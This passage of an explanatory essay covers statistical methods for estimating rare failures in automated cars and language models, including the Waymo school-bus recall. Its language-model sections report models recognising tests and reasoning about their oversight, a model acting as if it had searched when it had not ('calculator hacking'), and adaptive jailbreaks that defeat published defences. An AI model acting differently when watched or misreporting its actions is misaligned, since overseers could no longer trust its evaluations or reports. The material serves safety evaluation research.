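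The speed-up also depends on predicting which moves are dangerous to the car under test. The 2021 study used simpler driving models as stand-ins for the car. If the real car has a weakness that the stand-ins lack, the program won't favour the moves that trigger it, so the weakness will appear about as rarely as in ordinary traffic. To reduce this problem, the researchers kept a share of the normal moves even at the critical moments.

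All these estimates leave out crashes whose causes are missing from the simulated traffic. The recordings for the 2021 study came from dry motorways in daylight, and the 2023 study modelled only moving vehicles and the shape of the road, so neither crash rate includes crashes caused by fog or fallen cargo.

Subset simulation is a related method that breaks a rare failure into more common steps. Suppose a car comes within five metres of a pedestrian in 1 of 100 runs, within one metre in 1 of 100 of those, and hits the pedestrian in 1 of 100 of those. The probability of a collision is one in a million, but the tester can estimate each step from a few thousand runs. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of industrial testing, reports that practitioners already use similar techniques, but that the large number of variables in a scenario is a key limitation. The method also works best for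 failures that develop through near misses. If a car drives normally until it suddenly stops detecting a cyclist, there are no near misses to guide the search.

### Combining scenario frequencies with simulated outcomes

Engineers can also estimate risk by simulating scenarios in the proportions in which they occur on real roads. The European guidance on automated vehicles already adds up risks by scenario, and Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos show how to get the frequencies in *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment*. They found 6,316 cut-ins in more than 110,000 km of European motorway driving, about six per 100 km. They also recorded how speeds and gaps varied, so that engineers can simulate short and long gaps in realistic proportions.

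The frequencies are least certain for the extreme values that cause crashes. The German part of the data had only 161 cut-ins in 2,500 km. Suppose a car crashes only when the gap is shorter than 0.2 seconds, and none of the 161 gaps was that short. Such gaps could still make up to 1.9 per cent of cut-ins by the rule of three, or one every 830 km. How the engineer extends the curve beyond the data would determine whether the estimated crash rate is zero or alarmingly high.

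Op den Camp and colleagues argue that testing only critical situations is not enough, because a situation that is routine for one automated system may be dangerous for another with a different design. When scenario categories overlap, adding up their risks gives an upper bound on the total risk, but only if the categories cover the whole operational design domain (ODD). The calculation must also include cases in which the car leaves the ODD by mistake.

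### Estimating the chance of a rare answer

For language models, researchers can apply importance sampling to the model's random choice of words. Angell and colleagues first showed that a single try can miss many harmful answers. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of them harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. Over 10,000 tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests.

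To estimate how often a model gives unsafe answers without sampling so many, one group altered the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled answers from this version, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Yang and colleagues instead altered a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events in one set of tests, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. But they used small models and events that are easy to verify, such as whether particular words appear, so the gain may be different for harmful behaviour in a large model.

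Both methods start from a fixed prompt, and small changes to a prompt can greatly change how a model responds. When Angell and colleagues reworded a question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the model's behaviour when users ask the same thing in other words.

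### Forecasting from the worst queries in a small sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict what will happen when a model receives far more queries than its developer tested. They calculate each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording whether the query fails. A query that a model refuses every time in testing may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing that behaviour. The highest probabilities in a small sample of queries give some idea of how high they will go in a larger one.

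To extrapolate, they convert each probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and a straight line means it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast is therefore 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1 in 32,000, for the worst of 10,000 queries, and about 1 in 2,400 for the worst of 100,000.

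The straight line is an assumption about the tail of the distribution, where the few most dangerous queries lie. Extreme value theory, the statistics of such tails, shows that many distributions approach one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. Their method can go wrong if the sample is too small to show the real tail, or if the ten highest scores happen to be unusual.

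The researchers tested the method on attempts to get Claude models to give instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. Another model wrote the queries, and in most tests the unwanted behaviour was producing one specific sentence or keyword. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Forecasts within a factor of ten of the true worst-query probability | 72% |
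| Forecasts that were too low | 34% |
| Average error | 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50 |
| Average error of a simpler method fitted to all the scores | 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250 |

The average error is large for a method that usually comes within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A safety case that relies on such a forecast should allow for very large errors, especially underestimates.

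The forecasts covered deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the sample, but a popular model may receive billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. They did not study attackers who change their approach in response to the model.

Road safety researchers have also used extreme value theory to predict collisions from the closest calls in recorded driving. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), their results agreed with traffic statistics and required much less driving than a conventional statistical test, but the accuracy depended heavily on the measure of danger they chose.

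### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has a model in use can test a new one on real conversations instead of guessing what users will ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI takes anonymised conversations with the current model, removes the last answer and has the new model write its own. An automated grader then counts the bad answers. Because the conversations are a random sample of traffic, the share of bad answers directly forecasts the rate after release.

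The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It also compared the forecasts with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. This comparison is close to a direct test of whether known failures predict failures in use.

| Change of model and type of bad answer | Challenging Prompts, share unsafe | Replay forecast per 100,000 | Real use per 100,000 |
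|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to 5.1, extremism | 0% → 0% | 0.7 → 1.3 | 0.1 → 2.0 |
| GPT-5 to 5.1, hate | 11.7% → 15.9% | 12.2 → 20.2 | 11.4 → 38.0 |
| GPT-5 to 5.1, violent wrongdoing | 1.8% → 4.1% | 26.1 → 14.3 | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.2, sexual content | 6.6% → 3.9% | 56.2 → 37.8 | 53.0 → 88.7 |

In 13 cases, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 per cent), and the Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 per cent). Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremism, where the prompts drew no unsafe answers from either model and so predicted no change. Thirteen cases are too few for a precise comparison, but they suggest that prompts chosen because they caused failures are a weak guide to whether a problem will become more common.

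Replay was less successful at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall. Replay did better mainly where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate in 8 of 11 categories. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

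Samples of real traffic can also miss failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. A more capable model may also attract new uses that old conversations don't contain. The main study left out business accounts, software developers' direct access and conversations with attached files, so its forecasts provide little evidence about those uses.

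Outsiders can't replay a company's private traffic, but Williams and colleagues also tested forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The difference is surprisingly small given the age of the conversations, and it means an outside auditor could check a developer's forecast at least roughly.

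### Simulators that differ from real use

OpenAI's largest forecasting errors came mostly from differences between the test system and the real one. Williams and colleagues estimate that if the two had been identical, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The problem is harder for AI agents, which may edit files or contact other services, because the tester can't let an unreleased model act on live systems. In tests on conversations with a coding agent, another model simulated the responses of the agent's tools. At first, a model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. Giving the simulator the original code, past tool responses and other context raised this to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would give.

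Driving simulators have the same weakness. In the 2021 Michigan study, for example, every lane change took no more than one second, and each car chose its manoeuvre independently of the others. In the 2023 track tests, the car's tyres and brakes were real but the surrounding traffic was virtual, so the results are weak evidence about whether the car would detect real vehicles. The Joint Research Centre's guidance, by Ciuffo and colleagues, has an appendix on assessing the credibility of virtual tests.

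Engineers often check a simulator by repeating its failures on a track. If they repeat 20 of the 100 failures in the van example and only 5 occur again, they can reduce the estimated failure rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.5 × 10⁻⁶. But this check finds only false alarms. If the car would have failed on a road in 1 in 100,000 of the runs it passed in simulation, these missed failures would add 10⁻⁵ to the rate, five times the original estimate. Engineers therefore also need to repeat a sample of the passes, and this sample must be much larger because failures among the passes are so rare.

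### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could recognise one by having it read complete records of its own work and judge whether each came from a test or real use. They also checked the model's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested or monitored.

| Sign of test recognition in GPT-5.2 | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
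|---|---|---|
| The model classifies the record as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Its reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.20% to 26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| It reasons about how people oversee it | 61.87% to 76.03% (alignment tests only) | 0.12% |

Rates in replayed conversations were much closer to those in real ones, within a factor of 2.6 on all three measures. This is one of the best arguments for using replayed conversations. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, seem to have made many conventional tests recognizable as tests.

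The first row shows that the model can tell tests from real use when asked, not that it behaves differently in the two, but a difference in behaviour could matter a great deal. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the conversations it thinks are real and 0.1 per cent of those it thinks are tests. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests and mistakes 5 per cent of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in about 0.11 per cent of tests and 0.96 per cent of real conversations. The tests would understate the problem by a factor of about nine. Importance sampling can't correct this, because it only adjusts for how often each situation occurs, which works only if the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use.

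### Why reweighting has no fixed target against an adversary

Weights also work only if each situation's frequency in real use is stable. The frequency of wet bends doesn't depend on how a car handles them, but attackers choose prompts that work. Suppose the situation in the first example is a jailbreak instead of a van cutting in. Users try it once in 100,000 requests and it works 20 per cent of the time, so the failure rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶. If somebody then posts it online and it appears in 1 of every 100 requests, the failure rate rises a thousandfold to 2 × 10⁻³, although the model hasn't changed.

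If the developer blocks that jailbreak, attackers will switch to others, which then become more common. Past traffic shows what attackers did against the previous safeguards, but it can't provide weights for the new safeguards, because releasing them changes what attackers do. Kaur's comparison of benchmark prompts with ordinary queries doesn't solve this either, since an attacker can choose requests that are rare in both.

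Even a very low failure rate on a known prompt may offer little protection. If a prompt causes a failure on average once in 10,000 tries, an attacker who can automate 10,000 independent tries has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one.

Developers can still make good use of a search by separately reporting how often each kind of attack works and how often they expect people to try it. When a jailbreak spreads, readers of the safety case can then update the estimate of how often people try it and recalculate the risk.

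## What repairing discovered failures shows

A successful repair stops a discovered failure from harming people. Engineers disagree about whether it is also evidence about failures that nobody has found.

### Building confidence by removing doubts

The best argument for finding and fixing failures comes from eliminative argumentation, in which engineers list the reasons to doubt a claim and remove them one by one. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein write the resulting confidence as i|n, or "i out of n", where n is the number of doubts identified and i is the number removed. They stress that i|n is not a fraction and has little to do with the probability that the claim is true.

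They call a reason for doubt a defeater and distinguish three kinds.

| Defeater | What it puts in doubt | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | One of the 12 failure types still occurs |
| Undermining | A piece of evidence | The 1,000 clean runs tested an older version |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The tester did not find every failure type |

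On this view, each of the 12 failure types gave the developer a specific reason to doubt the system's safety, and a repair followed by a successful retest removes that doubt. A successful test is meaningful only once somebody explains which doubt it removes. This requirement is useful because it stops developers from padding a safety case with thousands of passes on tests that nobody expected the system to fail. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, a software company's account of its own practice, adds that the method makes good use of confirmation bias, because it asks engineers to argue that their system is unsafe.

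However, n includes only the doubts somebody raised. A developer who thinks of 12 problems and fixes them all has 12|12, while a more careful developer who thinks of 40 and fixes 36 has 36|40 but may well have the safer product. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge this. In their example of a keypad on a medical device, they list the doubt that the engineers may not have identified every relevant design error. They accept that people can always add further doubts, and that engineers stop when they judge that no credible ones remain. That judgement is harder for a learned system, because engineers can't read its rules to see where it might go wrong.

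### A worst-case bound on the remaining faults

Bishop and Bloomfield found a way to limit the harm from undiscovered faults without knowing what they are. Suppose a program contains a fault that causes a failure on any given run with probability λ, and engineers remove it the first time it does so. The chance that the fault is still there after T runs is (1 − λ)ᵀ, or about e^(−λT). If it is still there, it adds λ to the failure rate, so its expected contribution is

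λ × e^(−λT)

A common fault contributes little because testing almost certainly exposes it, and a very rare one contributes little because it seldom causes a failure. The worst case lies in between. The derivative with respect to λ is e^(−λT) × (1 − λT), which is zero when λ = 1/T, and the contribution is then 1/(eT). If there were N faults at the start of the runs, their combined contribution is at most

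N / (eT)

*A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, by Bishop and Bloomfield, states this bound for time in use. With 5 faults and 1,000 runs, the bound is 5/2,718, or 0.18 per cent per run.

The 0.18 per cent is an average over the possible test outcomes. In the worst case, each of the five faults causes a failure in 0.1 per cent of runs and has a 37 per cent chance of going undetected in the 1,000 runs, so about 1.8 faults remain on average. If all five went undetected, the failure rate would be 0.5 per cent.

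Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, extend the theory to the chance that a system gets through a period of use without failing. By the same reasoning, the chance that a fault stays hidden for 1,000 runs and then causes a failure within the next 1,000 can be as high as one in four. With five such faults, the chance that at least one does so can reach 76 per cent.

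The developer also has to estimate N. For Koopman's Car A, with 10 kinds of surprise and 30 million test miles, the bound is about 0.12 surprises per million miles, and the expected rate after repairs is about 0.05. For Car B, with 100,000 kinds, the bound is over 1,200 per million miles, although the real rate is about one. The bound is therefore informative only if there are few faults, and nobody knows whether that is true of a large neural network.

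### Assumptions that retraining breaks

The derivation assumes that engineers can remove a fault without changing anything else. That is roughly true of a wrong line in a conventional program, but retraining changes many of a model's internal numbers at once.

| Assumption | How retraining can break it |
|---|---|
| The repair removes the fault | The model may learn to handle the examples in training and still fail on similar inputs |
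| The repair adds no new faults | Better behaviour in one situation may come with worse behaviour in another |
| The other faults keep their failure rates | A fault that was too rare to notice may become common |
| Testing and use draw on the same inputs | Retraining leaves this intact for ordinary users, but attackers look for whatever still works |

The bound is easy to adjust for imperfect repairs. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the bound becomes N/(eqT), so repairs that work half the time double it from 0.18 per cent to 0.37 per cent. New faults are a bigger problem. A fault that retraining has just introduced has survived no runs, so the bound places no limit on how often it could cause failures.

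Bishop and Bloomfield suggest that their predictions may be relatively insensitive to broken assumptions over the longer term. That is plausible for a program that changes little between repairs, but a developer who retrains a model every few weeks may replace each version before then.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

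Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator. Its cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what others will do. This caused the feature to sometimes treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on.

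Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, before any citation for this fault. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month and installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses, so it could check whether Waymo's cars still passed them illegally after the company's updates. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Waymo told the district on 5 November that the updates were in place, and the district counted five more violations by 20 November. Some of these may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours, and Waymo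 declined. In an email on 24 November, the regulator asked Waymo about 19 incidents in Austin and whether it had a fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

On 5 December, Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo said it believed the fixes it had already made were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour session with two cars, and then saw two or three more violations. Such a session could easily have missed the problem. A car that wrongly passes one stopped bus in 500 would have an 82 per cent chance of making no such error in 100 encounters.

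By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 cases. One of them, on 12 January, had a different cause. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, the car stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

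The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in March that the district had issued 25 tickets since August. An assistant chief of the school police said that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but that "the Waymos were not learning". No child had been hit in any of these incidents.

In November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The total number of incidents is confidential, and the inquiry has not concluded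 that the fix failed.

The fix may have helped substantially even if most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete. If the regulator's count runs to autumn 2026, it also includes about nine months of school after the fix. In that case, slightly more than half of the incidents would have come after the fix even if it had cut the monthly rate by three-quarters. Waymo's statement is also limited, because the months since March include the summer holidays and a citation usually requires a camera or a witness. Without a count of encounters with stopped buses before and after the fix, outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

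### Repairing a case, a cause or a whole type

Fixing a failure can mean fixing one recorded case, one cause, or everything that leads to the same harm. Waymo's November update addressed a cause, which is much better than changing how the cars handle one street in Austin. But parents and regulators care about whether cars pass stopped buses, which can happen for several reasons. Even if the update worked perfectly, the car on 12 January could still have passed the bus for a different reason.

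Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, while Austin alone had documented 19 incidents by late November. Some of the difference may come from incidents that led to no citation or that Waymo had not yet analysed, but the gap was already a reason to look for further causes before calling the problem solved.

The January incident was a new type of failure if failures are grouped by the repair expected to remove them. But a claim such as "the car remains stopped for school buses" also requires grouping failures by outcome. Waymo had removed one reason to doubt that claim, that the software might classify the car as blocking the bus, but not another, that a remote assistant might give the wrong answer. A safety case should therefore list every known way the harmful outcome can happen and state which of these each repair prevents.

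In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record at school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. He also counts two failed fixes and asks how anyone can trust the company the next time it says a problem is solved. The question is fair, and a developer could answer it by publishing, with each repair, the failure rate it expects afterwards and the number of encounters needed to test that prediction.

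### Do repairs to language models carry over to new attacks?

Language model developers can extend a repair beyond the attacks they found by generating many variations of each attack and training a filter on all of them. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues tested this with a single example of each attack strategy. Their best filter reduced the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for attacks similar to the examples, and by a factor of more than 15 for attacks that differed from them. If attacks had succeeded 60 per cent of the time without the filter, those factors would lower the rate to 0.25 per cent for similar attacks and 4 per cent for different ones.

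The two results differ sixteenfold, but the second is still a real gain and shows that repairs can carry over to related attacks. It is weaker evidence of how well the repaired system would resist someone who studies it and looks for new attacks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Not all of the defences were repairs of discovered failures. The attackers were also experts with generous resources, so the result doesn't mean that a novice would do as well. It does show that a success rate near zero for familiar attacks can be compatible with almost any success rate for unfamiliar ones.

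Anthropic's published figure for its repair of the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak covers only that technique, so it doesn't show whether the repair helps against others. The bounties for successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers are more informative, because participants began a new search each time and high-risk attacks appeared to become rarer. But Anthropic also changed the design between versions, so training on past attacks may explain only part of the improvement.

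### Why repaired cases can't be used again as test evidence

Once a developer has used a failure case to repair a system, a pass on that case shows little more than that the repair is in place. In the running example, the developer could rerun the 60 failures and report 60 passes. Applying the rule of three to those passes would give a failure rate of at most 5 per cent, but the calculation would be invalid because the developer changed the system until it passed those cases. The 60 cases are still useful as regression tests.

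Fresh cases of the same types are a better test of a repair. The developer can set aside some failures of each type before the repair and test on them afterwards. This shows whether the repair covers the type or only the cases used to make it. It doesn't work for the 4 types that occurred only once, because the repair uses the only case.

To learn whether a repair also fixes undiscovered types of failure, the developer has to leave whole types out of the repair. Suppose the developer repairs a trial copy of the system using 9 of the 12 discovered types, then tests it on the other 3. If those 3 have disappeared as well, the repair has carried over to failures it was not designed for. But with only three successes, up to 63 per cent of unseen types could still remain, at 95 per cent confidence. The developer could instead make 12 trial copies, each leaving out a different type, and 12 successes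 would lower the limit to about 22 per cent. Even that limit is optimistic, because the copies share most of their training and all 12 types came from the same search. The types that search found may be easier to repair than those it missed.

Nobody should release a system with a known dangerous failure just to keep the test valid. The trial copies avoid this, because the developer can use all 12 types to repair the version that goes on sale. This requires much more training, which may be practical for a filter but not for a large model.

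Held-out cases also become weaker evidence if the developer looks at the results, changes the system and tests on them again, because the cases have then influenced the repair. Fresh random runs don't fully solve this if the developer keeps trying until a version passes, because a version can pass by chance. If 20 versions each fail in 0.3 per cent of runs, the chance that at least one completes 1,000 runs without a failure is about 64 per cent. A safety case should therefore state how many versions the developer tested before the one that passed.

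### How much evidence survives an update

Koopman points out that if the school bus violations were new in autumn 2025, Waymo's earlier safe miles were driven on different software and did not predict how the new version would behave around buses. Waymo's recall report supports the premise that the violations were new, since it dates the behaviour to the August release.

It would be excessive to discard everything after each update. Traffic recordings, scenario frequencies and lists of harms describe the world outside the system, so they remain valid until that world changes. Test results describe one version, and the developer needs a reason to apply them to the next. One such reason is a direct comparison, because

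new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of runs in which the two versions behave differently

Suppose the old version completes 1,000 runs without a failure, which puts an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on its failure rate. The developer replays 30,000 recorded inputs through both versions and finds no difference. By the rule of three, the versions differ on at most 0.01 per cent of inputs, so the new version's failure rate is at most 0.31 per cent, with at least 90 per cent confidence. A program can make this comparison without judging which behaviour is safe, so it takes little human work. If the versions differ in 2 per cent of runs, the limit rises to about 2.3 per cent until somebody examines those runs. Retraining a language model may change the wording of almost every answer, and the developer then has to decide which differences matter.

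The inputs also have to include the situations the update affects. A replay of ordinary driving might contain few stopped school buses. If engineers had tested the August release on a few hundred recorded encounters with stopped school buses, they might have seen cars move off where the previous version had waited.

Some repairs preserve earlier evidence better than retraining does. If a developer adds a filter that can only block a language model's answers, and changes nothing else, any attack that gets through the new system would also have got through the old one. Earlier evidence about how hard the system is to break therefore still holds, although the new system may refuse more harmless requests. Replacing one filter with another gives no such guarantee. Developers can rarely make an equally safe addition to a car, because a rule that makes it stop more often can leave it in the path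 of a train or an ambulance.
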